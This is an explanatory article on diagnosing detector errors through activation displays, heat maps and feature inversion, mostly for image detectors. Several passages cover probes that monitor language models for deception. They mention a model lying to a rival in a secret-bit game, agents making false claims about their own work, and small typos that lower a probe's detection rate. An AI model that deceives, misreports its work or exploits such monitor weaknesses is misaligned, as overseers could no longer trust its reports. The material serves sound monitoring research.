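# Explaining detector errors by visualising activations and generating inputs that match them

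## Detectors, activations and the possible causes of an error

A detector is a system that reports whether, and sometimes where, a given thing is present in an input or in a model's internal state. Examples include car finders in driving software and monitors that check a language model's internal numbers for signs of deception. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. When the report is wrong, the score does not show why. One way to find out is to examine the numbers the detector used to compute the score and generate other images or texts that produce nearly the same numbers. Researchers developed this approach for image detectors, and part of it carries over to language models.

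### Three detectors

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) are a hand-designed description of an image patch. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) used them to find people in photographs and found that they clearly outperformed the descriptions then in use. The gradient at each pixel gives the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how steep the change is. HOG divides the patch into small square cells and tallies the gradients in each cell by direction, giving steeper ones more weight. It then rescales the tallies within overlapping blocks of neighbouring cells to remove the effect of overall contrast, and joins the results into one vector. With common settings (a window of 64 by 128 pixels, cells of 8 by 8 pixels, nine directions and four cells per block), there are 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, so the vector has 3,780 entries.

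A linear classifier multiplies each entry by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get a score. To search a whole photograph, the program calculates this score at each position as it slides the window across the image, then does the same on shrunken or enlarged copies to find people of other sizes. It reports the windows whose score exceeds the threshold. Neural networks have long outperformed detectors of this kind, but HOG remains useful for explanation because anyone can work out by hand what information it keeps and drops.

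A neural object detector instead learns its description of the image. Its network is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, write a single-stage detector as F(I) = f(Φ(I)). The network Φ takes the image I and outputs a fixed number of candidates, each with a score for every category and the coordinates of a box. The post-processing f discards candidates below a confidence threshold, then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same category that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use one network to propose regions and a second to classify each region, with a filtering step after each.

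The third detector works on a language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a vector for each token. These numbers, at a given layer and position and for a given input, are an activation. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on such activations while the language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe computes

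s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w a vector of learned weights and b a constant, and it reports a detection when s exceeds a threshold. With the toy values h = (0.8, 0.3, 1.2), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a detection. Real activations have thousands of entries. A text also has many tokens, so the probe has to combine many scores into one. In the simplest of the probes that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks, the combined score is the average over all tokens. They choose the threshold on validation data, which they keep apart from the training and test sets.

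The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, which can be found in several ways. As a simple baseline, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, subtract the average activation for honest examples from the average for deceptive ones. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on a more elaborate method. They give the model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive, and fit a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to tell from the activations which instruction the model was given. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot just detect whether the statement turned out to be true.

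All three detectors base their final decision on a vector rather than the raw input. The space of these vectors is called the feature space. The vectors are HOG vectors for the sliding-window detector, the last internal activations before the class scores for the neural detector, and the activations at the chosen layer for the probe.

### Kinds of error

A false alarm is a detection where the target is absent. A miss is a target that the detector fails to detect. Detectors that draw boxes can also make a localisation error, in which they find the right object but put the box in the wrong place. The usual measure of box placement is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

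If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 25 pixels too far right and 12 too low, the boxes share a region of 75 by 48 pixels, or 3,600. Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 3,600 = 8,400 pixels, so the ratio of shared area to total area is 0.43. In many benchmarks, a match requires a ratio of at least 0.5, so this box counts as both a false alarm (it matches no car) and a miss (the car has no matching box). Someone who investigates the false alarm without looking at the picture will search for something the detector mistook for a car, when in fact it found a real car and misplaced the box.

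### Where the error can come from

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla et al., 2015) opens with a detector that reports a car in a patch of sea water. Computer vision researchers have long disagreed about what causes such errors. As Vondrick and colleagues note, some blame the features, others the training set, and others the learning algorithm. The threshold and the post-processing can also be at fault. Each cause requires a different fix, and a wrong diagnosis can mean spending a year collecting data that could not have helped.

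Features cause an error when they discard the information needed to tell a target from a non-target. HOG does not explicitly encode colour, is insensitive to changes in illumination, and does not change when an edge shifts slightly within its cell. If a target and a non-target differ only in these respects, they get the same feature vector, so any classifier gives them the same score, regardless of how it was trained or on how much data.

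A detector can fail because of its training data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game in which a language model holds a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe is trained only on ally conversations, its labels could mean either "the true bit" or "the answer the task calls for", since the two are always the same with allies. With rivals they are opposites. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a model that lied to the rival in every trial, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the true bit, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000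 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ambiguous labels, and because the prompt states the bit outright, the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Still, the true bit could be read from the activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

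An error can also come from the detector's learned decision rule. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew of software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The baseline probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe on the same layer, trained with prompts about overt lies, classifies it as honest. Across ten datasets, the baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.689, while probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that gap may come from quirks of each dataset that are unrelated to deception, but the layer evidently contained differences that the baseline direction did not capture.

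Since those probes had different training prompts, the error could come from the data as much as from the rule. The rule is learned from the data, so only an experiment that holds one of them fixed can separate their effects. Kramár and colleagues come closer to this by training probes repeatedly from different random starting weights, and they find that the results vary enough to make picking the best probe worthwhile. They also compare ways of combining token scores. With the same activations, averaging the scores over a very long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage until it barely affects the result, while taking the highest token score avoids this.

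Errors can also arise in the steps after the score. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise false claims in AI agents' reports about their own work, and tested it on transcripts of which 37 contained such a claim. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1% per neutral turn, the probe caught 7 of the 37 (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all of them. The probe and the activations stayed the same, so the 30 misses at the strictest setting came from the choice of threshold. The sample is small, and the percentages would probably change with another one. In an object detector, duplicate removal can cause similar errors. Two cars parked close together may each receive a good box, but if the boxes overlap beyond the permitted limit, suppression deletes one of them, even though the network found both cars.

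The score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes, because each can produce the same number. In the toy probe above, the activation (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) gave 0.9, and the activation (1, 0.1, 0) also gives 2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.9. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the score fixes one combination of them and leaves 4,095 dimensions free. The activation for a false alarm at 0.9 might lie among those of the true positives, which would suggest that the features had lost the information that distinguishes it from them. It could also lie far from anything in the training set, where the weights happen to produce a high score. Distinguishing these two cases requires the whole activation vector.

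### Many inputs, one activation

People can't interpret a vector of thousands of numbers by looking at it, so researchers turn it back into an image or a text. There is usually no single input to recover, because different inputs can produce the same features. For example, HOG uses the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40, each difference is 10, and the row 110, 120, 130, 140 has exactly the same differences. The row 10, 30, 50, 70 has differences twice as large in the same direction, but if the whole patch changes in that proportion, HOG's contrast rescaling removes the factor of two. All three patches end up with essentially the same description.

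The preimage of an activation is the set of all inputs that produce it. For a feature map f and a recorded activation φ, it consists of every x for which the distance between f(x) and φ is at most some tolerance ε, with ε = 0 for an exact match. In language models ε usually has to be above zero, since two differently worded texts seldom give identical vectors but may well give close ones. A matching input is a generated or retrieved input whose activations resemble those of the query case, which is the input whose detector output needs explaining. Matching the activations is a much stricter requirement than matching the detector's score.

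A good feature map normally collapses irrelevant differences between images, so a car in sunlight and the same car in shade should have similar features. Collapsing a relevant difference can cause a detector error. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) starts from the common hypothesis that representations collapse irrelevant differences, and reconstructs images from the representations to see which differences those are.

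### Three questions about one false alarm

Suppose a car detector reports a car, with a score of 0.91, in a photograph of a market stall where two dark barrels lie on their sides under a striped awning. An engineer can ask three questions about this detection, and researchers have developed a family of methods for answering each.

Attribution methods identify which parts of the input mattered to the score. They calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, or cover parts of the image and record how far the score falls. Here they might mark the two barrels and the shadow between them. The engineer would then know where to look, but would still see barrels there and have to guess what they have in common with a car.

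Activation maximisation searches for the input to which a chosen unit or direction responds most. To maximise the "car" score, the method starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step. The result might be an image filled with wheels and windscreens. It would be the same without the photograph of the stall, because the calculation doesn't use the query case. An input that produces an extreme response may also look quite unlike the ordinary images on which the detector makes errors.

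Inversion searches for images whose activations nearly match the one the detector computed for the stall. Suppose it finds several that show a low vehicle on two wheels. If running them through the detector's own network confirms the match, the stall and a car lie close together in feature space, and the features are the first cause to suspect. If every match still shows barrels under an awning, the features probably preserve the difference between the stall and a car. The engineer should then consider other causes, such as a training set with no market stalls, the weights, or a threshold set too low.

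## Recording the case and displaying its activations directly

Before explaining the false alarm at the market stall, the engineer has to reproduce it. She runs the same image file through the same decoding, resizing and pixel scaling, then through the detector with the same weights, threshold and duplicate removal. If the detector draws the same box and scores it 0.91 again, she can use this run as the query case. If the score changes, some part of the set-up, such as the resizing routine, differs from the original run, and the error may depend on that difference.

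The engineer should save the image as the network received it, all the candidates that existed before thresholding and duplicate removal, and the raw score. Many detectors turn a raw score z into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). A raw score of 2.3 becomes 0.91 and one of 4.6 becomes 0.99, so a large change in z makes little difference to the result near the top of the scale. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests explanations of detectors for AI-edited pictures, applies every explanation method to the raw score.

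For a language model, the record has to include the exact characters of the input. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far small typing changes rotate an activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. When they replaced a final question mark with a slash, the activation at the next token, where their probe reads, rotated by 26.4 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between the activations of two different prompts. A message that someone retypes from a screenshot may therefore be a different case from the one that caused the alarm.

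The most important layer to store is the one that feeds the final decision. Earlier layers help locate where a false resemblance arises. If the stall's activations resemble those of other dark, round objects at an early layer and those of cars at a late one, the resemblance to cars arose in the layers between. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has four main blocks, which produce grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image. Together the grids contain about 1.5 million numbers, or 6 megabytes, so there is little reason to store only some of them for a single case. For language models, David and colleagues sampled four depths, which in Llama-3.1-8B were layers 8, 16, 24 and 31.

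### Choosing the position

ResNet-50's last grid has 49 cells, each holding 2,048 numbers (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025, *FeatInv*). A channel is one of these 2,048 numbers taken across all the cells, so each channel is a 7 by 7 map. The input image is 224 pixels on each side, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the false box at the stall runs from (64, 96) to (128, 160), with the horizontal coordinate first. Dividing by 32 gives (2, 3) to (4, 5), so the box covers two columns and two rows. Those four cells hold 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 of the grid's 100,352 numbers.

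Boxes seldom line up with the feature grid, so the engineer can either take every cell the box touches or interpolate between cells. Faster R-CNN already crops the features under each proposed region to a fixed size, so for that detector it is natural to store the crop.

Drawing each cell as a 32-pixel square is only a convention, because the cell depends on a much wider area of the image. Convolutions combine neighbouring values from the layer below, so the region that can affect a cell, its receptive field, grows with depth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for it. The field of the cell in column u starts at pixel −P + uS and is r pixels wide, where S is the spacing between cells and P is the total padding (the blank border the network adds). For one implementation of ResNet-50, they list r = 483, S = 32 and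 P = 239. The leftmost cell's field therefore runs from −239 to 243, and the rightmost cell's from −47 to 435. The image occupies pixels 0 to 223, so every cell's field covers all of it.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect a cell more than pixels near the edge, because they can reach it through many more paths in the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this by calculating how much a unit's output changes with each input pixel. In a residual network for street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with a noticeable effect was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, a 32-pixel cell draws mainly on an area nearly five cells wide. The four cells under the barrels would then also carry information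 about the awning above them.

Detection transformers tie each box to a query rather than to particular cells. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, DETR. It has a fixed number of queries, learned vectors that gather information from the whole image over several layers. A small network then turns each query's final vector into one label and one box. The vector to store is therefore the final vector of the query that produced the false box. It may still reflect the other detections, since the queries exchange information in the earlier layers.

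Carion and colleagues apply the same small prediction network after every decoder layer during training, so an engineer can also apply it to the query's earlier vectors and see at which layer the "car" label first appears. *Reading Decoder Trajectories* (2026) similarly follows queries through the layers, at more than one image scale, to judge whether a detection of a small object is reliable.

For a probe, the position is a token or a set of tokens. Some probes read only the last token of the user's message, and David and colleagues show that small typos can make these probes less reliable. Mistyping a letter as one from a neighbouring key rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. With an average of 3.3 small edits per message, most of them near the end, a last-token probe's detection rate fell from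 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate of a probe that averaged the last 16 activations fell by less than one percentage point. Storing the neighbouring tokens as well lets the engineer check whether an odd score comes from a disturbance at a single position.

### Drawing the stored numbers

The simplest display shows one channel as a 7 by 7 grid of grey squares, with white for the highest value. There are 2,048 channels, and without a rule for choosing among them the engineer will eventually find one that is bright on the barrels by chance. One rule is to multiply each channel's value by the weight the detector gives it and look at the largest products. It also helps to compare the value with the channel's usual range, because a bright square means little if the channel is just as bright on most images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026)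 describes a similar picture for transformers, which shows the weight one attention head gives each image patch in place of the patch itself. The counterpart for HOG draws small strokes in each cell to show the edge directions, and people often struggle to recognise objects in the result.

A channel map shows where a channel responds, but identifying what it responds to requires other evidence. A channel whose map is bright over the barrels might respond to wheels, to cylinders of any kind, or to dark patches in shade.

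A map of activation size shows one number per cell, the length of the cell's activation vector across all channels (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Large values mark where the network responds strongly. Two cells can look identical on this map even if they have no active channel in common, because vectors such as (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both have length 5. The map can therefore show that the barrels stand out from the cobbles, but not whether their activations resemble those of a car.

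Projecting the vectors to three colours keeps some of that difference. Principal component analysis finds the three directions along which the stored vectors vary most, and each cell's coordinates on them become its amounts of red, green and blue. Cells of the same colour are alike along those three directions. The engineer has to use the same directions for every picture so that the colours can be compared.

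The projection discards the other 2,045 dimensions, and the detector may rely mainly on those. A barrel and a car door can then have the same colour but very different scores. Using the detector's weight vector as one of the three axes avoids this. Whole detections can also be projected, with one dot per vector. *MI-DETR* (2025) plots the final vectors of 20 queries this way using t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together. Distances between far-apart groups in a t-SNE plot mean little.

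The nearest-neighbour display shows examples instead of colours. The engineer runs the detector on labelled images, stores one vector for each box (for instance, the average over its cells) and lists the stored boxes closest to the query case. As with matching inputs, real cars among the neighbours suggest that the features may be at fault, while correctly labelled barrels and crates suggest a problem with the weights or the threshold. Barrels labelled "car" point to labelling errors.

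The result depends on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose the query vector is (1, 2), a stored car has (2, 4) and a stored barrel has (1.5, 1.5). The barrel is nearer by ordinary distance, at 0.71 against 2.24, but the car is nearer by angle because its vector points in the same direction as the query. The measure should match how the detector treats vectors, so the angle is better if the detector scales them to a common length before scoring.

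The search returns a nearest case even when nothing in the store is close. To judge whether that case is close, it helps to compare its distance with the typical distance between unrelated cases, as David and colleagues do for their typos.

The most direct display for a probe colours each token by its own score, w·h + b. Suppose a probe for cyberattack requests averages its token scores and flags any input whose average is above 0.5. It flags the harmless question "Which ports does the scanner check by default?", whose nine tokens score 0.1, 1.9, 0.4, 0.2, 2.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.8. Without "ports" and "scanner" the average would be 0.43, so those two tokens account for the false positive.

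Deleting the two words from the question could have a different effect, because each token's activation also contains information about the tokens before it. For the same reason, the highest score may fall on a full stop or a closing word several tokens after the phrase that caused it.

### Heat maps for a single detection

The displays so far show activations whether or not they affected the score. A heat map is meant to show only what affected the score. The earliest kind for neural networks, the saliency map, shows the class score's gradient (its sensitivity to a small change) at each pixel. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, from 2017, works on the channels of a late layer instead. It calculates the gradient of the score at every cell of every channel, averages each channel's gradients into one weight, adds up the channels using those weights and sets negative results to zero (*Introduction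 to Computer Vision*, 2026). The result has the layer's resolution, 7 by 7 in this case, and software then stretches it over the photograph. Neukirch and colleagues point out that this stretching relies on a strong assumption that each cell corresponds to the patch of image beneath it.

Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. In a detector, its averaging step can highlight objects other than the one being explained. Suppose an image has a car in each of two cells, and a channel has the value 2 in both. The score for the left-hand box depends only on the left cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 on the right. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by it, so both cars get a heat of 1. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right. In practice, it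 also smooths the gradients slightly to reduce noise, and in crowded scenes some heat still appears on neighbouring objects. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes a related fix, SSGrad-CAM++, which keeps Grad-CAM's channel weights and adds a separate map of where each channel mattered.

ODAM can explain any number the detector outputs, including a single box coordinate, which helps with localisation errors. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit that also makes a map for each coordinate, gives the example of a cat whose predicted box overlapped the true one by only 0.69. The map for the box's lower edge was brightest at the end of the tail.

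In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) explain the outputs of detection transformers without using gradients. Their method maps the attention weights with which a query gathers information from each part of the image. It combines the maps from several layers in two ways. An arithmetic average keeps regions that mattered in only some layers, while a geometric average favours regions that mattered in all of them. The maps take little extra computation, but attention weights show where a query collected information, and later steps may have ignored some of it. Xiang and colleagues themselves cite findings that raw attention often misrepresents the basis of a decision.

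D-RISE, introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), needs only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas the methods above need access to its internals. It covers random parts of the image, typically with 5,000 different masks, and runs the detector each time. For each mask, it finds the new box most similar to the original and multiplies three numbers: the overlap between the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector provides one, the new box's objectness (how likely it is to contain any object). If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the mask gets a weight of 0.36. The heat map is the weighted sum of all the masks. It can show evidence outside the box, such as the tap above a sink or the poles beside a pair of skis.

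D-RISE also separates a false detection from a true one in the same image. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a scan with two predicted boxes and only one real nodule. D-RISE gave each box its own map, while the other methods in the comparison highlighted both. However, D-RISE is slow, taking about 3 minutes per image compared with 2 milliseconds for an ODAM map, according to Zhao and Chan.

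A weak response is harder to interpret than a strong one. *FireRescue* (2025) attributes a detector's failure to detect some fire trucks to the near-absence of heat over them, but a map of the evidence for a detection would be faint there whatever caused the miss.

### Det-LIME and the black ice

Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026) developed Det-LIME, a masking method for checking wildlife detectors on drone photographs. It builds on LIME, which divides an image into superpixels (small patches of similar colour), hides different sets of them and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient is its estimated importance. Ordinary LIME explains one result per image, which is of little use when a detector finds many penguins in one photograph.

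Det-LIME looks in each masked image for a box that has the same class as the original detection and overlaps it sufficiently. The score for that detection is

s = w · min(p, 0.95) · (0.7 + 0.3 · IoU)

where p is the new box's confidence, IoU its overlap with the original box and w the weight given to that detection. If several boxes qualify, the highest result counts, and if none does, the score is zero. With w = 1, a confidence of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.8, the score is 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89. The cap at 0.95 stops one very confident detection from dominating. Zhou and colleagues chose these constants after pilot runs.

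The method adds up the scores of all the detections and fits one linear model to the total. It then multiplies each patch's coefficient by the share of the patch that lies inside a given box, and by a factor that shrinks with distance from the box's centre. This factor is 0.22 at a corner of the box.

Both steps limit what the maps can show. All the animals share one linear model, so the maps separate individuals mostly by their boxes. A false alarm also shares its coefficients with the real seals around it, unless the user runs the method on that detection alone. A patch entirely outside the box gets zero, however much the score depended on it. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues found that a tap helped a detector identify a sink, but a Det-LIME map would omit the tap unless its patch overlapped the box.

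Zhou and colleagues evaluated the maps with two measures. The attribution ratio is the share of pixels with a brightness of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, that fall inside the animal's true box. The hit rate is how often the brightest pixel falls inside that box. They compared Det-LIME with LIME and two more stable variants, S-LIME and DLIME, on a Faster R-CNN seal detector and a YOLOv9 penguin detector. The table gives the results for the 75 seals and 279 penguins that the older methods had singled out, which is the fairest comparison.

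| Method | Seals, attribution ratio | Seals, hit rate | Penguins, attribution ratio | Penguins, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 22.1% | 25.3% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| S-LIME | 36.3% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 28.7% |
| DLIME | 37.3% | 52.0% | 40.2% | 36.2% |
| Det-LIME | 52.3% | 96.0% | 39.8% | 98.9% |

Det-LIME itself concentrates the heat near the centre of the box, which makes its high hit rates less impressive. On penguins, its attribution ratio was no better than DLIME's. The evaluation also left out detections that matched no real animal, so it didn't measure how well Det-LIME explains false alarms.

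The evidence on false alarms consists of individual pictures. In one, the seal detector drew a box around a patch of black ice. Det-LIME's heatmap mostly highlighted dark, high-contrast texture inside the box, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the detector relied on a superficial likeness between seals' bodies and cracks or melt patterns in the ice. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gave a diffuse map that spread beyond the box, although in other pictures it followed the animals' outlines more closely than Det-LIME did. For one seal in the black-ice picture, Det-LIME's strongest response fell on nearby ice or other background rather than clearly on the body. The penguin detector's false alarms included albatrosses, and many were at the edge of the picture or where rock met grass.

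The likeness between seals and ice is plausible, but the map is weak evidence for it. The box already surrounded black ice, and the method highlights only areas inside the box, so it could hardly have highlighted anything else. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* sets a stricter standard by requiring that deleting the highlighted area change the score more than deleting random areas, a blob in the centre or the image's edges. For Det-LIME, a suitable control would be deleting a blob in the centre of the box. Zhou and colleagues leave deletion tests to future work.

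### Where the evidence lies and what it represents

Even a heat map that passed such a test would not show what caused the error. As *PIEDet* (2026) notes, such maps show which regions mattered but generally not what concepts the model represents there. With the black ice, the network may have given the ice and a seal nearly the same features. Or it may have given them different features but learned too little about bare ice to use the difference. The second explanation is a real possibility because Zhou and colleagues removed photographs without a seal from the training set to keep empty scenes from dominating it. They suggest adding examples of ice and rock without animals, which should help in the second case but would do little in the first unless the added training also changed the features.

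If a nearest-neighbour search returned only seals, that would cast suspicion on the features. But those seals might share the ice's dark colour, oblong shape, approximate size and pale background, and the list would not show which of these properties the activations had recorded. Similarly, in the stall example, the engineer may know that the evidence lies on the barrels and that the nearest cases are cars, but not whether the network represents two wheels, a low dark body or just a shadow with a bright edge above it.

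## Generating an image from recorded activations

To find out which properties of the stall the activations recorded, the engineer can search for an image that reproduces them. With f as the detector's feature map and φ as the recorded activation, most inversion methods look for an image x that makes this sum small:

||f(x) − φ||² + R(x)

The first term measures the mismatch by summing the squared differences between the candidate's activations and the stored ones. For example, candidate activations of (1, 0, 3) and stored activations of (2, 0, 1) give 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, while an exact match gives zero. The second term, R(x), is the prior, a penalty that is larger for images that look less like photographs. If two candidates match equally well, the one with the smaller penalty is preferred.

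A two-pixel image shows how much the prior contributes. Suppose the detector keeps only the difference in brightness, f(x) = x₁ − x₂, and the recorded value is 0.4. Infinitely many pairs match exactly, including (0.4, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (−3, −3.4). (Brightness can be negative because image software often subtracts the average first.) Let R(x) = λ(x₁² + x₂²), where λ is very small. Every exact match has the form (t + 0.4, t), and (t + 0.4)² + t² is smallest at t = −0.2, so the search returns (0.2, −0.2).

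The activation fixed only the difference of 0.4, and the prior set the average brightness to zero. A penalty on the distance from 0.5 would have selected (0.7, 0.3) from the same recorded value. It would be wrong to conclude from either answer that the detector had stored the brightness of the first pixel.

The result also depends on the weight λ, because the whole sum is smallest at x₁ = 0.4/(2 + λ) and x₂ = −x₁. With λ = 0.01, the first pixel is 0.199, which is close to an exact match. With λ = 2, it is 0.1, so the two pixels differ by only 0.2, half the recorded value. A strong prior can therefore produce a tidy image that no longer matches the recorded value.

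In real networks, the activations also leave much of the image for the prior to determine. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-50's last grid of activations has 100,352. Even if each activation removed one dimension from the space of possible images, more than 50,000 dimensions would remain free.

### Searching over the pixels

The most direct method starts from random noise and computes its activations. It then calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the sum, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* applied this method to HOG and convolutional networks. The method inverted HOG more accurately than the alternatives of the time, and the paper showed that several layers of a convolutional network keep photographically accurate information about the image.

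*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the two penalties used in that work. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values. A pixel at 2 adds 64 times as much to the penalty as a pixel at 1, while small values add almost nothing, so the penalty prevents extreme brightness without pushing the whole image towards grey. The other is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has one, so this penalty is lower for images with flat patches and few edges.

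Some later methods square the differences between neighbouring pixels. A sharp edge from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the penalty, while the gradual row 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 adds only three times one ninth, or ⅓. Soft edges in such a reconstruction may therefore come from the penalty and be poor evidence about the detector.

Pixel search needs no training, but it has to run the network forwards and backwards many times for every image. It also needs a feature map whose gradients lead towards a good match. In the 2013 paper *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues tried it on HOG with numerically estimated derivatives and got poor results. They blamed HOG's sensitivity to noise and the many local minima, which are points where every small change makes the match worse although a much better match exists elsewhere.

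### Paired dictionaries

Vondrick and colleagues avoided the gradients by learning a dictionary with two halves. Each entry pairs a small picture with a feature vector. If the columns of a matrix U hold the pictures and the columns of V hold the vectors, the method assumes that one list of coefficients α describes both an image and its features:

x = Uα and φ = Vα

To invert a feature vector, the program first finds the coefficients α that minimise ||Vα − φ||² + λ||α||₁. The second term penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. The program then adds the pictures together, weighted by the same coefficients. Suppose one entry pairs a picture of a dark disc with the disc's HOG vector, and another does the same for a horizontal edge. If 0.8 times the first vector plus 0.5 times the second comes close to the stall's HOG vector, the reconstruction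 is 0.8 times the disc plus 0.5 times the edge.

Learning the dictionary of about a thousand entries from a million training patches took a few hours, but was only needed once for each kind of feature. After that, each inversion took less than two seconds on a four-core processor. The method only needs images paired with their features, so it works for features with no usable gradient. Vondrick and colleagues later applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and got blurry pictures with roughly the right shapes and colours.

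The dictionary is now the prior, because every reconstruction is a mixture of a few learned pictures. HOG does not explicitly encode colour, yet reconstructions from a dictionary of colour patches often had the right colours for grass and sky, though the colours of man-made objects were arbitrary. Grass came out green because grassy texture and green tended to occur together in the training photographs. If the engineer inverted the stall's HOG vector and got a red car, the red would not show anything about what the detector had recorded.

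The method never runs f on the image it produces. HOG is not linear, so the HOG vector of a mixture generally differs from the mixture of the HOG vectors, and the match is only approximate. To test how much is lost, Vondrick and colleagues computed HOG on a reconstruction and inverted the result. The second picture had lost only a little fine detail. Measuring the distance between the reconstruction's HOG vector and the original one would have been more direct, because their test compares two pictures from the same dictionary.

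They also tried a program that repeatedly added random triangles, keeping each one only if it improved the reconstruction. It recovered more fine detail than the dictionary did, but took days to run.

### Whether people can recognise the reconstructions

Vondrick and colleagues compared the dictionary with three simpler ways of inverting HOG. Exemplar LDA trains a small detector for the feature vector being inverted, runs it over a large collection of photographs and averages the highest-scoring windows. Ridge regression treats pixels and features as jointly Gaussian and predicts the most likely image with a single matrix multiplication. Direct optimisation searches mixtures of a fixed set of simple patterns for an image whose features match.

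The experiment used 2,000 windows, each containing an object from one of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2011, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Online workers who had passed a qualification test saw one inversion at a time and chose a class, and three workers judged each window. Other workers saw the standard HOG diagram of small strokes instead. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time. The table also shows how closely the pixels of each inversion correlated with those of the original, where 1 is perfect.

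| Picture shown | Pixel correlation | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar LDA | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Direct optimisation | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| Paired dictionary | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| Standard HOG diagram | – | 19.1% |
| Standard HOG diagram, shown to computer vision PhD students | – | 23.3% |

Exemplar LDA reproduced the pixels best, but people recognised its pictures less often than those from the dictionary. It averages many photographs, which gets the broad areas of light and dark right and so raises the pixel correlation, but blurs the outlines that people use to recognise objects. The test also made recognition harder by excluding photographs of the object's class from exemplar LDA's collection, so it had to build a sheep, for example, from pictures of other things. Ridge regression also produces blurred images, because its prediction averages over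 the small edge shifts that HOG ignores.

The dictionary's results varied by class, and other methods did better on some. With the dictionary, workers recognised 58.5% of cars and 67.6% of people, but only 9.1% of potted plants. They recognised more cats with direct optimisation (38.1% against 19.9% with the dictionary) and more bicycles with the HOG diagram (40.5% against 30.7%), probably because wheels appear in the diagram as a distinctive ring of strokes.

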